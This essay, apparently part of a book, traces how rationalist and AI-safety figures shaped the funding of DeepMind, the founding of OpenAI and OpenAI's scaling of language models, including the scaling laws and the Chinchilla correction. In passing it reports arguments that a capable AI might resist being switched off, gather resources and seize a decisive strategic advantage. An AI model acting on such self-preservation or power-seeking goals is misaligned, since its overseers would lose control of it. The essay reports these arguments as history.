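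At first Thiel mostly matched other people's donations, with $100,000 in February 2006 and half of a $400,000 fund in 2007. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists the Thiel Foundation's total as $1,627,000. The institute depended heavily on him. Its staff said in an interview that they had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, of which $250,000, or between a third and a half, came from Thiel (Open Philanthropy 2011). *SIAI—An Examination*, a LessWrong review of the institute's tax filings, found that he and several other big donors provided most of its revenue.

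For Thiel these were fairly small sums. He pledged $3.5 million to anti-ageing research in 2006 and $500,000 in 2008 to a group that wanted to found new societies at sea. He has since turned against Yudkowsky, and in recent lectures he said that the Antichrist of this century would be "someone like Greta or Eliezer". It would be an exaggeration to call his investment in DeepMind rationalist money, though the community gave him a place to meet the founders and perhaps some of his interest in AI. In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, an excerpt from her book, Hagey argues that Yudkowsky profoundly influenced Thiel's early AI investments.

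### The introduction

Shane Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009 at University College London. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video-game designer before he earned a doctorate in neuroscience, and he had wanted to build AI since he was about 17. He and Legg planned a company with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's family who had worked in charities and local government.

Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit in August 2010, and Hassabis also attended. According to the blog Millicosm's review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Thiel. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction to Thiel.

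Hassabis approached Thiel at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house. He knew that Thiel had played chess, so he talked about the bishop and the knight, which players value about equally although they move in different ways. He thought the tension between them made the game so rich. Thiel was interested enough to meet all three founders the next day. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," Hassabis told the Times. In a 2017 talk quoted in Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), he said that Thiel, who had never invested outside the United States, decided to invest during the first pitch meeting.

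Hagey and Mallaby credit different people for the investment in DeepMind. The title of Hagey's excerpt credits the relationship between Thiel and Yudkowsky. Mallaby's book, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), gives much of the credit to Hassabis's charm and to Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's venture-capital firm, Founders Fund. Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that Thiel was interested but kept his distance, while Nosek was looking for the next Elon Musk and insisted on the deal. The other partners balked at investing in a London company, so Nosek promised to fly there for board meetings.

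The difference partly reflects whom Hagey and Mallaby interviewed. Hagey conducted more than 250 interviews for *The Optimist*, many of them with Altman's family, friends and colleagues. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis and spoke to about a hundred people inside the AI industry, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, where he is a fellow. Both interviewed Thiel. A founder is likely to remember his own pitch better than the help he had getting the meeting, so Mallaby's version may give Yudkowsky too little credit, though the two versions are compatible.

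Hassabis and Legg could probably have easily found someone other than Yudkowsky to introduce them to Thiel. Hassabis had spent a year planning how to win Thiel over, and Legg was speaking at a conference that Thiel had helped to create. The conference mattered more than the introduction, because the founders had no product and lived in London, and few other events would have put them near a billionaire who took AGI seriously.

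### Yudkowsky's influence on Legg

Hagey also credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders. She must mean Legg, who had the closest ties to the institute, though Metz and colleagues write that all three founders had some connection to Yudkowsky. *The Infinity Machine* gives Legg's ideas a more academic origin. He wrote his 2008 doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", under Marcus Hutter, who had defined a mathematically ideal agent that could learn to act well in any computable environment. No real computer could run it, but according to the book, Legg used the theory to work out that an extremely capable machine might resist being switched off, because it could not achieve its goal afterwards. In his 2011 interview with LessWrong, he called AI his "number one risk for this century".

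Legg could have learned from both Yudkowsky and Hutter. Yudkowsky had been making the argument about danger since around 2000, when Legg was already interested in AGI, and Hutter's mathematics would have made it more exact. By Legg's own account, Kurzweil's forecast made a company seem worthwhile. So Yudkowsky probably influenced what Legg feared more than what he decided to build.

DeepMind's founders worked on building AI despite their fear of it. Metz and colleagues write that the founders believed their understanding of the risks made them uniquely suited to protect the world. Suleyman told the newspaper that the aim was to reduce the technology's harms without stopping its development. Yudkowsky had once held a similar view. He at first wanted to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI, and after he turned to its dangers, his institute still hoped for some years to build a safe version itself.

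### What the investors paid

Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) in DeepMind. Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, a newsletter essay that draws on Mallaby's book, dates the deal to December 2010 and says the money bought nearly half the company. Mallaby gave Ferriss round figures of $2 million at a $4 million valuation.

Musk invested about two years later, after meeting Hassabis at a conference that Founders Fund had organised. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk explained that he wanted to settle Mars in case disaster struck the Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not thought of that, and the warning soon led him to put money into DeepMind so that he could be closer to the technology.

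Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has stronger ties to the rationalists than either Thiel or Musk. He donated to the Singularity Institute and said that he had found no organisation in his part of the world that took the problem as seriously. Writers often name him alongside Thiel as one of DeepMind's original backers. When one did so online, Tallinn replied that this was "moderately misleading". His fund did not invest in the first round, but it joined the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company. That stake was worth roughly $6.5 million at the price Google later paid.

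DeepMind's third round, in 2013, nearly failed, and the company came close to missing payroll. It wanted $65 million and expected Founders Fund to lead. Nosek had promised Hassabis that the firm would, but his partners kept asking what the product was, and at the last minute the firm refused to lead. The LessWrong review of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* reports that Thiel had already lost interest by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Suleyman turned to Solina Chau of Horizons Ventures, which invested for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. According to the book, the round raised just over $25 million, including $13.6 million from Chau and $9.2 million from Founders Fund.

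Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $650 million. The founders insisted on a ban on military uses and an independent board to oversee any AGI, and they turned down Facebook, which would have paid them more but would not accept those terms. Hassabis also wanted to use Google's computers and to stop raising money. Mallaby estimates that Google spent nearly $10 billion on DeepMind's research over the following decade, about 4,000 times the amount of Thiel's first cheque.

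### Whether somebody else would have paid

DeepMind had few other sources of funding in 2010. Mallaby writes that "there was no other capital available", and Hassabis has said that "finding initial funding for this was very hard". Tremendous' *Why Almost Every Investor Passed on DeepMind* (2026), a post by an angel investor (someone who puts their own money into new companies), defends the investors who declined, on the grounds that DeepMind had neither a product nor revenue. A prominent AI researcher had called Hassabis's plan "just nonsense", and computers were still bad at recognising a cat in a photograph.

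One other investor, the British angel David Gammon, agreed to back the company if the founders could persuade his wife and three sons. They pitched to the family at home, and the vote was unanimous. Cambridge Angels' *David Gammon* records that he later served as a director of DeepMind. "I couldn't have got this off the ground without David Gammon," Hassabis told Mallaby. If that is literally true, a man with no known link to the rationalists was as necessary to DeepMind as Thiel was. More likely, each investor shortened a desperate search, though nobody knows by how much.

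Interest in AI had grown sharply by the end of 2012. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto published AlexNet, their image-recognition network, and then auctioned themselves to technology companies. Baidu, the Chinese search company, opened the bidding at $12 million, and Google won at $44 million while the bids were still rising. DeepMind also bid but dropped out early. Metz and colleagues report that Google and Facebook were both trying to acquire DeepMind by the end of that year. Chau, who met Hassabis in 2012, later wanted a bigger share of the third round than the $2.5 million DeepMind first offered her.

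The auction is the best evidence about what would have happened without Thiel, because DeepMind did not cause it. A year before DeepMind published its first famous paper, bidders valued three people with a good result in image recognition at $44 million. Investors who would not listen to Hassabis in 2010 would surely have listened in early 2013. Assuming he and Legg would have kept trying, Thiel's money brought the company's start forward by at most two years or a little more. The true figure is probably about a year, since they might have started smaller with Gammon's money or found another eccentric backer in 2011.

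That estimate assumes that the founders would have stayed together. Mallaby thinks that Hassabis would have been happy to work at a university if one could have supported the project, and by 2013 Google might have hired him and Legg separately. In that case, besides saving time, Thiel's investment created a separate laboratory with a single aim, which had about fifty researchers by the time big companies were looking to buy it.

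Tallinn's share was too small to have changed DeepMind's course, unless it covered the payroll in the worst weeks of 2013. Others were already investing when he joined, and in the third round Chau wanted to invest more than she had been offered.

### From Atari to language models

DeepMind's early work had little to do with language. Its first famous system, DQN, learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the reward. DQN received only the pixels on the screen and the score. Its neural network estimated how many points each possible move would eventually bring.

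Earlier attempts to combine neural networks with reinforcement learning were often unstable, partly because one frame of a game is almost the same as the next. A network that trains on frames in order keeps adjusting to the current situation and overwrites what it learned earlier. DeepMind's researchers stored the program's past moves and their results in a large memory, then trained the network on random samples from it. In December 2013 they reported that DQN had beaten all earlier methods on six of seven games and human experts on three.

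Engineers who pretrain a language model do not have this problem, because the text exists before training begins and they can shuffle it. Reinforcement learning later became important to language models, and Legg and others at DeepMind co-wrote an early paper on human feedback with OpenAI researchers. But OpenAI trained its chatbots with a different algorithm, which its own staff had developed.

The main line of development from neural networks to GPT bypassed DeepMind. Researchers elsewhere in Google invented the transformer in 2017. Mallaby told Ferriss that Ilya Sutskever read their paper the day it appeared and ran down the corridor to tell his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford to drop everything and build a language model on it. Sutskever explained that he had been thinking about how to model sequences since his doctorate in Canada. Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as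 brute force. The LessWrong review says that DeepMind underestimated scaling around 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result.

DeepMind did contribute to language models once it took them seriously. In 2022, two years after GPT-3, its researchers showed that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they trained them on. DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about four times as much text as its own 280-billion-parameter model, using the same amount of compute, and the smaller model performed better. This result changed how other companies trained their models.

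Before 2020, DeepMind probably affected language models most by alarming the people who then founded OpenAI, partly to counter Google's control of DeepMind. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind and was furious when Google got it. The oversight board that DeepMind's founders had demanded met only once, at SpaceX in August 2015. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, both attended and later backed OpenAI. Hassabis felt that they had used what they heard there to double-cross him.

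Starting DeepMind a year later need not have delayed OpenAI by a year. Google would still have had Hinton's group, and Musk would still have had reason to quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought it prejudiced to prefer humans to intelligent machines. If DeepMind had started in late 2011, Google could easily have owned it by 2015. Thiel's investment mattered a great deal to language models only if, without it, DeepMind would never have existed and nothing else at Google would have frightened Musk and Altman as much.

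## The founding of OpenAI and the $30 million grant

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Altman and Musk co-chaired it, Sutskever directed the research, and Greg Brockman, a former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, hired the staff. Altman and Musk set out to build AI even though they thought it might wipe out humanity. Rationalists had been publicising that danger for fifteen years, so critics hold them partly responsible for the laboratory.

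### Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference

The community's case reached Silicon Valley's leaders mainly through Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014. Bostrom argued that a machine better than people at AI research could improve itself, perhaps very quickly. He also argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so nobody should assume such a machine would want anything people value. Whatever its goal, it would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. If one project got far enough ahead of the others, it would have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to determine the world's future alone.

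Readers could take the danger of a single winner as a reason to slow down or to make sure the right people won. Bostrom himself warned that competitors in a race would skimp on safety, and recommended collaboration.

Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman praised it early the next year. But both men were interested in AI before they could have read it. Musk had heard about the danger from Hassabis around 2012. In February 2014 Altman wrote a short blog post that called AI an important trend people were probably ignoring, and he cited the Stanford researcher Andrew Ng's idea that a single algorithm might account for all learning. He later told Bloomberg that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 "because I was saying I wanted to start an AGI effort" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The book probably did more to convince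 Altman that AI was dangerous than that it was worth building.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit whose founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. Attendees included Musk, Sutskever, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson, Christiano and DeepMind's three founders. An accompanying open letter called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, but not for slowing AI development. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for such research.

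In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), Ben Landau-Taylor, an industrial analyst who has long known the rationalists, treats this conference as the immediate inspiration for OpenAI. He notes that Musk and Sutskever signed the letter and became co-founders within the year. He describes the institute as funded by Open Philanthropy to popularise Yudkowsky's views, though Open Philanthropy's first grant to it came that summer, after the conference. The order of events fits his claim about OpenAI, but Altman, who proposed the laboratory, does not seem to have been in Puerto Rico, and the founders' published emails never mention the conference.

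### What the founders wrote at the time

Those emails are public largely because Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit. The messages from 2015 and 2016 are better evidence of the founders' motives than anything they have said since, because the founders were not yet fighting over the company.

Altman told Musk in May 2015 that nobody could stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first. In June he sent Musk a plan, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, for a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people had AI seemed safest to him. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people would decide how to use the technology in doubtful cases: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz,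 the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Musk replied, "Agree on all". In October Altman proposed a safety board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to Field in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

Musk worried most about who would control AI. In November he suggested calling the laboratory Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He was prepared to take time away from Tesla and SpaceX for it. If he really believed that AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", he wrote, "then action should follow belief". The following February he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Brockman and Sutskever shared some of this fear. In September 2017 they wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They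 agreed with Musk that Hassabis might create one, but objected that Musk's terms for a new company could make him the dictator instead.

This is very close to Bostrom's worry about a single project that gets far enough ahead to decide everything. But neither Bostrom's name nor Yudkowsky's appears in the emails, though some passages are blacked out. Musk could have developed the same fear by watching Google buy DeepMind. The only rationalist text in the emails is the Slate Star Codex essay that someone sent Musk three weeks after the launch, and it argued against OpenAI's plan.

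OpenAI's founders came up with the plan to spread AI widely themselves. Yudkowsky and Bostrom mainly feared a machine that nobody could control. It hardly matters who owns such a machine, and giving it to more people makes it harder to contain. Musk and Altman combined the community's estimate of how powerful AI would be with a more traditional fear of monopoly.

In April 2026, Musk gave a jury a simpler explanation: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026). He testified that he had asked Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, Page said that would be fine so long as AI survived (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). He also said that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time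 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Musk had an interest in telling the story this way, since his case depended on showing that he had paid for a nonprofit alternative to Google. The timing is also uncertain. The New York Times investigation by Metz and colleagues places the quarrel at a birthday party in July 2015, after Altman had proposed the laboratory and Musk had agreed to the plan, but other accounts put it as early as 2013. Musk's emails clearly show that he feared Google, but not that one insult led him to back the laboratory. The verdict doesn't settle the question, because the jury never reached the merits of his claims after finding that he had sued too late, according to Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026).

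The mission also helped OpenAI to hire. Brockman's notes on pay show that Facebook had verbally offered one founding researcher, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI first offered its founding team $175,000 each, then raised this to $275,000 plus some stock in Altman's start-up incubator, Y Combinator. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits "massive counteroffers". He told Musk the recruits were saying that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Altman was reassuring his main donor and may have exaggerated, but people did turn down a lot of money to join.

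### Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post. In a second post, Altman suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for accelerating AGI.

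Altman was needling a critic who thought that companies like his would kill everyone, and few things could have stung Yudkowsky more than hearing that he had helped. It also suited Altman to suggest that his fiercest opponent shared the responsibility. These motives make his remark weaker evidence than it seems to people who blame the rationalists for the AI race, who often quote it as testimony from the person best placed to know.

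Some of it is still true. Yudkowsky did help DeepMind by introducing its founders to Thiel. Altman's blog posts from early 2015 already showed the community's influence, and he had no reason to tease anyone then. There is much less evidence for his claim about the decision to start OpenAI. In December 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could remember, he had never met Altman, so any influence must have come through his writing or through other people. It is also hard to see how Yudkowsky could have done "more than anyone else", given that Sutskever had co-created AlexNet and then run OpenAI's research.

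That same month Altman credited Musk instead. "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you," he texted Musk, in a message that became public before the trial (Fortune, 2026). He was trying to get Musk to stop attacking the company in public, so this was flattery too. Both statements could be true, since a company can need several people, but Musk's part is well documented. He supplied money, recruited researchers and persuaded the chipmaker Nvidia to sell OpenAI one of its first new supercomputers.

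Yudkowsky thinks the launch was a disaster. In 2021 he wrote that it had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else its founders had done in their lives mattered by comparison. He believed researchers had been starting to cooperate over the danger, and that Musk had replaced this cooperation with a contest over who would own the technology. DeepMind's founders and OpenAI's future founders had both attended the Puerto Rico conference, which gives his account some support. But the cooperation cannot have been very strong if Altman was proposing a rival to Google less than five months later.

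### Open Philanthropy's grant

In March 2017, fifteen months after the launch, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. This was sixty times what Open Philanthropy had given MIRI in 2016. According to *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), it was more than all the funder's other AI-safety grants combined.

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained why it made the grant. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and in response Open Philanthropy proposed general support, with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. He and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance, and he planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what the money paid for.

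The funder argued that people could work effectively on AI safety only with help from the laboratories building advanced AI. OpenAI and DeepMind were the two it knew of that were clearly trying to build advanced AI, employed top researchers and were advancing the field. The funder thought that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the result than organisations that only studied the risks. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early enthusiasm for distributing AI broadly, but by 2017 it knew of no clear disagreement between them.

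Open Philanthropy also disclosed that its technical advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were researchers at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which laboratories mattered most, so at least two of the people it consulted about OpenAI worked there. The advisers were right about OpenAI's importance, but the arrangement made it harder for Open Philanthropy to consider whether to fund OpenAI's work at all. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of this work went into advancing AI rather than making it safe.

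Hoffman suspected that OpenAI gained more than money from the grant. He argued that if $30 million was not a meaningful sum to OpenAI, the main benefit was an endorsement, because the leading funder of AI safety now supported the project. His argument depends on how large the grant was relative to OpenAI's income.

OpenAI's income was much smaller than its publicity suggested. Musk had wanted to announce $1 billion in commitments, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and had promised to cover whatever others did not provide. According to OpenAI's later figures, reported in Fortune (2024), Musk gave the nonprofit less than $45 million and its other donors gave over $90 million. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was about 22% of the roughly $135 million total, and about a third of the money that did not come from Musk. In 2016 Microsoft also offered OpenAI $60 million of computing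 for $10 million. If that $50 million discount counts as a donation, Open Philanthropy's share of the total falls to about 16%.

The grant probably mattered most in its first year. Musk usually gave $5 million a quarter, twice the rate of the grant, but Field lists an August 2017 email in which Musk's money manager asked whether to keep withholding the latest payment, and Musk agreed. A month earlier, Sutskever had asked to expand OpenAI's stock of graphics chips from 600 to 5,000. He estimated that this would cost no more than $18 million over the next year, so one instalment of the grant would have paid for more than half.

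Even so, the grant did not create OpenAI, which already had a staff, a computing deal and other donors. Without it, OpenAI might have put off some research, and would probably have gone to investors sooner or pressed its first donors for more of what they had pledged. But Karnofsky's presence may have slowed OpenAI by discouraging it from seeking the much larger sums that investors could provide. When the founders discussed becoming a profit-making company in September 2017, Altman reported that Karnofsky was "irked" and might give a larger sum if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman guessed at $100 million, though Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. OpenAI stayed a nonprofit for another year and a half, partly because the founders had fallen out over control. Together, the grant and Karnofsky's involvement probably sped up or slowed OpenAI's progress by no more than several months, and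 it isn't obvious which.

### Whether the warnings persuaded people to build AI

Landau-Taylor thinks the community did most of its damage through its message. He argues that to warn people about superintelligent AI, rationalists had to convince them that it was "achievable and supremely powerful". Ambitious people who believed this had a strong reason to build it, and those who also believed it was dangerous could tell themselves that they would be more careful than their rivals.

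He says he saw the problem coming. In 2013 he asked a couple of leading rationalists, including the head of MIRI, why they expected their campaign to help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. Both already knew the objection and told him it was entirely plausible that the campaign would make things worse. Neither, he writes, argued that the benefits would outweigh the risks or seemed especially interested in the question. This is one critic's memory of private conversations twelve years earlier, and the others may remember giving better answers. But the objection was obvious, and he says nobody then considered it new.

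Altman's proposal to build the technology he feared closely fits what Landau-Taylor describes, and Musk saw the irony. When Musk asked Nvidia's chief executive for the supercomputer in April 2016, he wrote that OpenAI aimed to develop safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

The argument works less well for the other founders. Sutskever had worked on neural networks since he was a student, and he left a job at Google to continue the same research. Brockman has traced his interest in AI to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines. Money and power also mattered, and those motives did not depend on Bostrom's ideas. In their letter of September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of "financial return" drive their decisions. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and how it connected to his political goals.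 Musk was asking for more than half the shares in the proposed company.

Deep learning was also thriving by 2015 for ordinary commercial reasons. According to Brockman's notes, Google paid one researcher, Ian Goodfellow, $765,000 a year, mostly in stock, and Facebook paid one engineer $800,000. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000, compared with OpenAI's 600. These companies were paying for better search results, translations and advertisements, and would have continued even if nobody had warned them about superintelligence. The companies that bought the chips and the researchers who made neural networks work are a better answer to Landau-Taylor's question of who has accelerated AI more than the people who warn about it.

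Still, nobody had to aim at AGI to improve translation and advertising. Altman's recollection that AGI was almost unmentionable in 2014 supports Landau-Taylor, because the rationalists were among the few people who had been talking about it seriously. They helped make AGI a respectable goal for a handful of rich people, and this was probably their largest contribution to OpenAI, much larger than the grant.

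Altman might have started an AI laboratory without the warnings, since he already wanted one in 2014. It seems much less likely that Musk would have paid for it, or that researchers would have given up so much money to join. OpenAI would probably have started a year or more later, or as an ordinary company. In the meantime, Sutskever and his colleagues would have kept working on neural networks at Google and elsewhere.

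## The scaling of language models at OpenAI, 2018 to 2020

Between June 2018 and May 2020, OpenAI made its language models about 1,500 times bigger. Researchers with no known ties to the rationalists or the wider AI-safety community built the first one. A team under Dario Amodei, who had joined OpenAI to work on safety, led the push for the largest. If people who feared AI sped up language models through technical work, they most likely did so at OpenAI in these years.

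### Radford's models and Sutskever's conviction

Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, started the series. In 2017 he, Sutskever and a colleague trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next character. One of its units came to track whether a review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews. The network was an older kind that reads text one step at a time. Radford then switched to the transformer, which Google researchers published that summer, because it can relate all the words in a long passage to one another and is easier to train on many chips.

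GPT-1 followed in June 2018. Radford and three co-authors, including Sutskever, trained a transformer with 117 million parameters to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. They then trained it a little more on labelled examples of each task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. It beat the best earlier systems on nine of 12 tests. Two Google researchers had already published a version of the idea of training on plain text first in 2015. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists several other forerunners.

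As early as 2014, Sutskever argued in a conference talk that a very large network with a very large dataset was bound to succeed. He was not entirely consistent, since in a 2016 email to Musk he ranked ideas above computing clusters. But he had helped to build AlexNet, where a bigger network had beaten cleverer designs, and Brown and colleagues credit him as an early advocate of scaling up models like GPT. He and Radford had good reasons from their own field to try scaling, and nothing suggests that either of them got the idea from people who worried about AI.

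### How Amodei's team took the lead

The fullest account of what happened next is Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025). Hao, a technology journalist, began covering AI in 2018 and spoke to OpenAI's leaders and scientists, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has written on LessWrong that, in their experience, Hao is not a reliable source on the company. The people who later founded Anthropic are central to this story, so her account of their motives calls for some caution. The published papers largely support her account of who did the work.

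Hao writes that GPT-1 got little attention, but that it earned Radford more of OpenAI's computing power. Amodei was overseeing research on training AI from human preferences, which had started with a simulated figure learning to do backflips. He wanted to try it on something that could discuss what people value, but GPT-1 was too weak, so he and Radford began working together. Radford collected a bigger and more varied set of text, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models on it, ending with GPT-2. The GPT-2 paper lists Radford first among its six authors, and Amodei and Sutskever last.

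After GPT-2, many people at OpenAI who had doubted that language was a promising route changed their minds. Microsoft was about to invest $1 billion in the company and build it a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for a single language model, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues preferred to grow the models gradually, which they thought more scientific. Amodei refused to compromise, and the leadership supported him. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scale, Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible.

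The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors and an unusually detailed list of their contributions, which ends with "Dario Amodei designed and led the research." Amodei, Tom Brown, Ben Mann, Nick Ryder and three others wrote the software that spread such a large model over many chips. Radford advised on language and had first shown, with earlier models, that few-shot learning happens. Brown and colleagues credit Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with first predicting that a giant model would keep improving. Amodei, Brown, Mann, Kaplan and McCandlish later helped found Anthropic.

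Not everyone on this team had links to the community. Kaplan, for example, was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University and a close friend of Amodei's from graduate school. But Brown and colleagues also thank the OpenAI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving for early discussions about scaling language models, so safety researchers were involved in deciding to build GPT-3 as well as in studying it afterwards. Radford and Sutskever deserve most of the credit for the method, and Amodei's team deserves most of the credit, or blame, for how soon OpenAI applied it at such a large scale.

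### The scaling laws

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) reported the measurements behind the plan. Kaplan and McCandlish led the work and Amodei guided it. The team trained many transformers, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. The team also varied the networks' shape, the length of the passages and the number of passages processed between adjustments to the model. For each model they measured the average penalty, −log *p*, on text it had not seen.

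The shape hardly mattered. A network could be 40 times wider relative to its depth with only a slight effect on its error, provided the total number of parameters stayed the same. Size, data and compute mattered a great deal, and each followed a power law, meaning that multiplying the input by a fixed number always cuts the error by the same percentage. For compute, the formula is

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.05

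where L is the error and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a whole day. The formula assumes that the developer picks the best size of model for the compute and has enough text. Working it through for five budgets gives the following figures. The last column converts the error into the probability that the model typically gives to the token that comes next.

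| Compute, petaflop/s-days | Predicted error | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 19% |

Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by about 11%, so halving the error takes roughly a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. These are poor returns by most standards, but they were steady, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending at the largest sizes they tried.

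That steadiness made it easier to justify spending millions of dollars on a training run, which is usually a gamble. With a power law, researchers can train a series of small models for a tiny fraction of the price, fit a line to the results and predict the large model's error. If the large model misses the line, they also know that something has gone wrong. Because a model's shape mattered so little, OpenAI had no reason to wait for a better design before spending the money. Kaplan and McCandlish used the laws in this way to guide the choice of model and data for GPT-3. Its error roughly followed the trend, though Brown and colleagues thought the curve was perhaps starting to bend.

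Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the error does not predict particular abilities, just as smooth economic growth does not show which technologies will produce it. They had no theory of why the laws held, so they could not say when to trust them. They also found that at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, their compute formula would predict a lower error than their data formula allowed, so at least one of the formulas had to fail by then. They estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that this point was many orders of magnitude beyond the models they had studied. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, within a factor of three of that point.

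### The correction of 2022

Kaplan and colleagues also gave some bad advice. They concluded that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model more than five times bigger but train it on only about twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, points out that this looks odd given their own formulas, in which doubling the data reduced the error by about 6% and doubling the parameters reduced it by only 5%. They reasoned that a bigger model learns more from each token, so it needs fewer tokens to reach a given error.

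In March 2022, Rae, Vinyals, Sifre and colleagues at DeepMind tested OpenAI's advice by training more than 400 models. They found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times more compute, a developer should therefore train a model about three times bigger on about three times more text. They traced part of the disagreement to how OpenAI had judged short training runs. Engineers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of training, but OpenAI had used results from partway through longer runs, before this final stage. That made training on less text look worse than it was, which distorted the trend.

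Developers usually summarise the result as 20 tokens for each parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, and that the measured returns to increasing each are almost equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes as compute grows. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each parameter. By the rule, the same compute would have been better used to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

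DeepMind's Chinchilla outscored both a larger DeepMind model and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. This result supports the scaling hypothesis, because it showed that a given amount of compute could achieve more than people had thought. But it counts against OpenAI's 2020 plan, which put too much of the budget into model size. A smaller model would also have been cheaper to run for customers.

### The safety reasons for building bigger models

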